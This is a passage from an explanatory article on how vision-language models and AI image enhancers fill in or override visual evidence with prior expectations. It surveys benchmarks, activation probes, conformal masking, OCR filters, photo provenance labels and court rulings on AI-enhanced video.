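The correction multiplies the posterior odds by the likelihood ratio raised to the power α. With α = 1, the program counts the evidence twice. On the poor scan above, the posterior odds are about 10 to 1 for "problem". Multiplying by the 100 to 1 evidence for "prbolem" a second time changes the odds to about 10 to 1 for "prbolem".

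If the scan is poor, the original answer was the better bet and the correction makes it worse. If the scan is clean and the model has extracted only 100 to 1 from evidence worth a million to one, the correction leads to the right answer. The model's probabilities are identical in both cases, so the program can't use them to tell whether the correction will help. This may partly explain why contrastive methods improved some transcripts of Greek and Arabic and worsened others. On a stained page, the gain is zero for both spellings, so contrastive decoding doesn't change a guess that only fills a gap.

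### Changing the image

An edited image is closer to a model's usual input than no image at all. Like CounterCount, PriVE-Bench pairs ordinary pictures with edited ones, but it covers more than counting. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed expected parts of objects, changed the number of visible parts, and altered logos and the colours of common objects. They also made brain MRI slices in which the tumour region and the surrounding tissue came from different types of scan.

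They classify each response as correct, prior-following or other. The prior-following error rate is the share of responses that give the usual answer even though the edited picture shows something else. The table gives averages over the five subject areas for six of the eight models, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, edited pictures | Prior-following errors, edited pictures | Change in accuracy when shown both | Change in prior-following errors when shown both |
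|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +7.8 | −8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | +9.5 | −14.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | +10.1 | −18.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | +11.4 | −9.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −8.0 | +6.9 |

When models got edited pictures wrong, they nearly always gave the usual answer. The rates are probably higher than they would be with neutral questions, because the prompts stated the usual expectation before asking about the picture. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

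The last two columns show the results when the models received the original and the edited picture together and had to compare them. Seven of the eight models became more accurate. The original contains no information about what the edited picture shows, so adding it would have helped little if a model had already used all the evidence in the edited picture. The improvement suggests that the models had left some of that evidence unused, although the original may also have shown them where to look.

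However, the second picture changed the task as well as the input. When an expected part was missing from an object, comparing the two pictures lowered accuracy in seven of the eight models. Sun and colleagues suggest that seeing the ordinary object may have strengthened the expectation or made the question harder. Qwen3-VL-8B's prior-following errors fell by 18.7 points, but its accuracy rose by only 10.1 points because some of its answers became unclear instead of correct.

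Making the evidence easier to see had less consistent effects. Sun and colleagues gave the models either a crop of the relevant region or an enlarged view of it beside the whole picture. The better of the two raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-5's by 4.5, but only one of the six open models improved, by half a point. Someone had already located the relevant region for these tests, but in ordinary use the model would have to find it.

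### Predicting mirages from activations

Testing an answer by removing or editing the image requires an extra run of the model for each question. A probe trained on the model's activations could in principle recognise an unsupported answer from one run. To train their probe, Ben-Levi and colleagues labelled answers that a model gave with the image present. They called an answer mirage-like if the model, when run without the image, gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if it said that it could not answer.

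The two kinds of answer might differ in topic or length, and a probe could learn that difference instead. So the researchers paraphrased each question four times and looked for cases where a small wording change switched the model from one label to the other. This gave them pairs of answers to nearly the same question about the same image.

Simple linear probes trained on these matched pairs were right in 57–75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, on balanced test sets where guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right in 45–67% of cases and did worse than the probe in every comparison, so the activations seem to contain information beyond the wording. When the researchers trained on all labelled answers instead, the word-based classifier beat the linear probe on Qwen3-VL-32B by about 16 points. This suggests that without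 the pairing, a probe's success could come largely from differences in wording.

Probes given the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 71–97% on the matched pairs and up to 98% on all examples. But the labels come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, so their input contained much of what defined the right answer. These probes also need a second run, which removes the practical advantage.

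The labels have the same weakness as image gain, because they can wrongly mark an answer as a mirage when the question and the image both support it. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the labels a heuristic and their own results correlational. To find out whether the activations the probes detect cause mirages, researchers would have to alter those activations and see whether the answers change.

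## How should an answer that rests on the prior be marked for its user?

A useful warning shows which part of an answer lacks support, how likely that part is to be wrong, and what else would fit the input. In the number-plate example from the first section, where the fifth character was a smudge, a note such as "fifth character unreadable: B about 60%, 8 about 40%" would let an investigator look up both plates. The label "enhanced with AI" would not show the investigator that there is a second plate to check.

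The right warning also depends on whether the model filled a gap or overrode the evidence. If a stain covers part of a word, looking at the page again won't help, so the user needs the other possible readings. If the word is printed clearly, pointing the user to it is enough.

### Four forms of warning

The table shows how each form would work for the smudged plate.

| Form | What the user receives | What is missing |
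|---|---|---|
| Mask over the image | a shaded patch on the fifth character | what else the character could be |
| Blank in the text | ABC1_23 | that only B and 8 fit |
| Alternatives | ABC1B23 (60%) or ABC1823 (40%) | nothing here, but the list can get long |
| Refusal | no reading | the six legible characters |

Listing alternative answers gives the user the most information, but four doubtful characters with two readings each could produce 16 plates. Listing the options for each character separately is shorter, but it doesn't show which options belong together. With the two-pixel camera, "2 or 8" for each pixel would suggest that (2, 2) and (8, 8) are possible, but a reading of 5 rules out both. Pham Van and Tran's two-voiced reader avoids this problem by reporting each source's complete answer.

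Refusal makes sense when no part of the answer has support, for instance when the image is missing, and developers can train models to decline then. When a page is mostly legible, refusal withholds too much text that the model can read.

### Calibrating a mask

A program that draws a mask needs a cut-off for how doubtful a pixel must be before the mask covers it. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models*, set the cut-off by conformal prediction, a family of methods that check a score of doubt against examples with known answers and derive a limit on the error from the results. Their method works with any image enhancer, including one that users can reach only through a company's online service:

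1. Collect n sharp photographs that are not in the enhancer's training data, and shrink them. These form the calibration set.
2. Enhance each small photograph several times and compute how much the outputs vary around each pixel. This variation is the doubt score.
3. Compare an enhanced version with the original to get a local difference at each pixel. This can be the difference in colour, on a scale from 0 to 3, or the same difference after blurring both images slightly. It can also be 1 where a person has marked a difference and 0 elsewhere.
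4. For a possible cut-off t, trust every pixel whose doubt score is at most t. Record the largest local difference among the trusted pixels of photograph i as its fidelity error, Lᵢ(t).
5. Among the doubt scores that occur in the calibration set, choose the largest t for which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the average fidelity error that the user will accept.

In a new photograph, the program then masks every pixel with a doubt score above t. The 3 in the formula stands for the new photograph's own error, which is unknown, so the formula uses the worst possible value. If the calibration photographs and the new one come from the same population, each of the n + 1 photographs is equally likely to be the new one, so the new photograph's expected fidelity error is at most α.

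Suppose people have marked every visible difference in 99 calibration photographs. A photograph's fidelity error is 1 if its trusted area, the part outside the mask, contains any marked difference, and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.1, at most one new photograph in ten should have a visible difference outside the mask.

| Cut-off t | Average share of the image trusted | Photographs with a marked difference in the trusted area | (Errors + 3) / 100 |
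|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 35% | 7 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 50% | 14 | 0.17 |
| none | 100% | 60 | 0.63 |

The program chooses a cut-off of 2. With fewer than 29 photographs, 3/(n + 1) alone would exceed 0.1, and the program would have to mask everything even if it had found no errors. (When the difference can only be 0 or 1, a 1 in place of the 3 would be enough, and the minimum would be nine photographs.)

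If some calibration photographs were in the training data, the enhancer may reproduce them too well and make the cut-off too loose. Adame and colleagues prove that the limit then rises to at most α(n + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration photographs that were new to the enhancer. If 50 of the 99 had been in the training data, the limit would double to 0.2.

### How much of the image the mask covers

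Adame and colleagues calibrated masks for SinSR, a diffusion enhancer, on 1,600 photographs and tested them on another 400 from the same collection. The table shows the average share of the image that the masks covered.

| Permitted error, α | Masked, using differences marked by people | Masked, using blurred colour differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 77% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0% |
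| 0.3 | 50% | 0% |

When error is measured by colour difference, the mask disappears at 0.2 because SinSR's largest error per photograph averaged only 0.14 to begin with. But a small colour difference can change what a picture shows. When people marked the differences instead, the mask at 0.1 covered nearly three quarters of the image.

This may be partly because the doubt score misses invented details that the enhancer repeats every time. The guarantee still holds, because every such detail in the calibration set counts as an error and lowers the cut-off. But a lower cut-off also masks a lot of correct detail.

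The paper also proves that the trusted area has an average accuracy of at least −20 log₁₀ α decibels. This guarantee is weak, because at an α of 0.1 it is only 20 decibels, and SinSR's images already averaged 26.8 without masking.

### An average guarantee

The guarantee limits the average error over many photographs, not the error on any one of them. Suppose 95% of the photographs are landscapes, which have an error outside the mask 5% of the time, and 5% show number plates, which have one 90% of the time. The overall rate is 9.25%, within the permitted 10%, even though the mask fails on nine out of ten number plates.

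An investigator who enhances only plates would need a calibration set of plates. A mask calibrated on scans of healthy brains has no guarantee for patients with tumours. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so a set drawn from the right population can still, by chance, produce a cut-off that is too loose.

### Withholding doubtful transcriptions

When a model reads text from images, a program can release the readings that pass a reliability check and send the rest to a person. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a model read each image five times, once unchanged and four times after slight shifts, crops or rescaling. Their program discards readings that are too long for the visible writing. It releases the most common reading if at least three remain, at least half of those agree exactly and the others are not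 too different. Otherwise it withholds the text.

They tested this on photographs of words, such as those on signs. The last column shows a simpler filter that releases about the same share of readings and chooses them by the probability the model gave to its own text.

| Model | Test set | Share released | Character error rate, no filter | Character error rate, released text | Character error rate, probability filter |
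|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | IIIT5K | 89.5% | 110.5% | 8.4% | 30.9% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | ICDAR 2013 | 89.0% | 147.4% | 9.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemma3 | IIIT5K | 94.9% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma3 | ICDAR 2013 | 93.0% | 20.1% | 3.7% | 22.5% |
| GLM-OCR | IIIT5K | 95.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| GLM-OCR | ICDAR 2013 | 96.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Error rates can exceed 100% because a model sometimes writes far more text than the image contains. The filter catches these cases very well. For LLaVA-Phi3 on IIIT5K, it cut the share of readings with an error rate of at least 200% from 3.37% to 0.03%.

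The filter is much worse at catching ordinary mistakes. Only 76.7% of the words it released were exactly right, and 13.2% of the words it withheld were right too. Out of 1,000 words, it therefore releases 895, including about 209 with an error, and withholds 105, including 14 that were correct. Without the filter about 300 would be wrong, so it catches fewer than a third of the wrong readings. A stricter setting that requires all the remaining readings to agree released only 67.7% of the words.

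Moving an image slightly doesn't weaken the model's prior either, so a model that turns a clearly printed "prbolem" into "problem" may well do so in all five versions and pass the filter.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested a simpler rule on their Greek and Arabic books, which withheld text based on its length. It didn't improve the median error rate in either language, but the rare runaway outputs that such a rule is meant to catch barely affect a median. They warn that unsupported words can enter digital editions and search indexes as if they were faithful transcriptions, and they recommend human review and a record of where each text came from. A mark in the transcript helps later readers only if it is copied into those editions and indexes along with the text.

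### Labels on phone photographs

Consumer products use much coarser warnings. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, Pro Res Zoom uses generative AI to fill in detail at magnifications of 30 to 100 times. According to Android Authority, these pictures get the same "Edited with AI tools" tag as pictures in which the user has erased or moved an object with generative AI.

The tag belongs to the picture's Content Credentials, a digitally signed record of how a file was made. IPTC, a standards body for news media, explains that the phone gives every image a source type, such as "computational capture" for ordinary photographs. Because the source type applies to the whole image, someone who zooms in on a distant street sign can learn that generative AI was involved, but not whether the camera captured the letters or the model generated them.

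Two other design choices further protect the user. *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* reports that the zoom does not enhance people and that it saves the original beside the new version. The owner can compare the two, but someone who receives only the enhanced picture can't.

Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain why Google attaches credentials to every photograph the camera takes. They cite research on the implied truth effect, in which people wrongly assume that unlabelled content is free of AI when only AI content carries a label.

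A mask could mislead in the same way if users assumed the uncovered part of an image had been verified. In the example with 99 photographs, up to one picture in ten would still have a visible error in that part. Adame and colleagues say their masks are easier to interpret than earlier displays, which show a range of values or a continuous score for each pixel. But they judged this from example images and did not test how users read any of the displays.

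### A photograph sharpened with ChatGPT

A dispute in November 2026 shows why the location of invented details matters. On the night of the US midterm elections, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for *The Free Press*, posted a picture of a woman at an event for Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan. Her caption listed designer goods she had seen there, including Valentino heels and a Chanel bag. *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag and shoes in the picture had details that the real designs lack, according to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*. Reingold then said she had used ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen the image, but maintained that the woman was really wearing those items.

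She may be right, but the sharpened picture is poor evidence of the brand, because a model that identifies a blurred bag as a Chanel is likely to add Chanel details whether or not the camera recorded them. Readers would have learned from a label naming ChatGPT that the picture was altered, but not whether the logo was in the original. Publishing the original beside the altered picture would have let them check.

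### Enhanced video in court

The leading American ruling on enhanced video is *State v. Puloka*, from a 2024 murder trial in Washington State. Resch describes the case in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defence lawyers. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of a shooting on a phone, and the defence hired a videographer to enhance the blurred recording with software that included Topaz Video AI. The videographer did not know what videos Topaz had been trained on or whether it used generative AI.

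The prosecution's forensic analyst testified that the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the program had generated most of them. Ordinary bicubic enlargement to four times the width and height also generates 15 of every 16 pixels, so the pixel count alone doesn't show that anything was invented. The analyst's stronger point was that the AI program had added information and removed some that was in the recording, whereas bicubic enlargement calculates new pixels from neighbouring ones by a published formula that anyone can repeat.

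The judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts had not reviewed the method, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. He also found that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened". The jury saw the original recording and convicted the defendant. The trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but Resch, writing after the ruling, knew of no published US decision that had approved such video as evidence.

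Resch advises lawyers to look for tattoos, logos or text that change shape between frames, because a program may predict each frame separately. He warns that a video without such signs may still have been enhanced. He also suggests questioning experts about Cohen and colleagues' theorem on uncertainty and realism, although it can't show that a program invented a particular face or weapon.

Courts have been less receptive to doubts with no specific basis. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports on *State v. Amyda*, in which a defendant argued that AI could have fabricated a video of a sexual assault. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the video's use because the victim had recognised her room, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the defence had no evidence of manipulation. If the mere possibility of AI fabrication were enough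 to exclude a recording, any genuine recording could be excluded.

People can rely too heavily on AI output even when it is clearly labelled. At a sentencing hearing in Arizona, the family of a man killed in a road-rage shooting played an AI-generated video in which he appeared to address the court. According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure began by explaining that it was "recreated through AI". The judge relied on the video anyway, and in September 2026 the appeal court threw out the sentence of ten and a half years. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that the court thought the video carried "undue emotional weight". This is one judge's response to an openly artificial video, so it is only indirect evidence of how jurors would treat an enhanced recording.

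The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a report that calls for national standards on AI-enhanced footage and for training judges and jurors to evaluate it.

### False alarms and missed inventions

A system should warn more readily when an unnoticed error would do more harm and when checking takes less effort. A check is worthwhile if the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm of missing it, outweighs the effort of checking. If missing a wrong name in a police file is 100 times as bad as spending a minute comparing the name with the scan, a clerk should check every name with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Hardly any check is worthwhile for a holiday photograph, because an error there does little harm.

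Suppose a person checks every word the filter withholds and always corrects it. On the figures for LLaVA-Phi3, using the filter on 1,000 words requires 105 checks and leaves 209 unnoticed errors. Releasing everything leaves 300 unnoticed errors, and checking everything requires 1,000 checks. The filter is the best choice only if avoiding one unnoticed error is worth between about 1.2 and 4.3 checks. Below that range the operator may as well release everything, and above it a person should check every word.

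A more accurate filter would widen this range, but a more cautious one might not, because it also sends more correct words for checking. Masks have the same problem. When a mask covers 73% of a photograph, the user has to doubt most of the picture and still doesn't know which details were invented.
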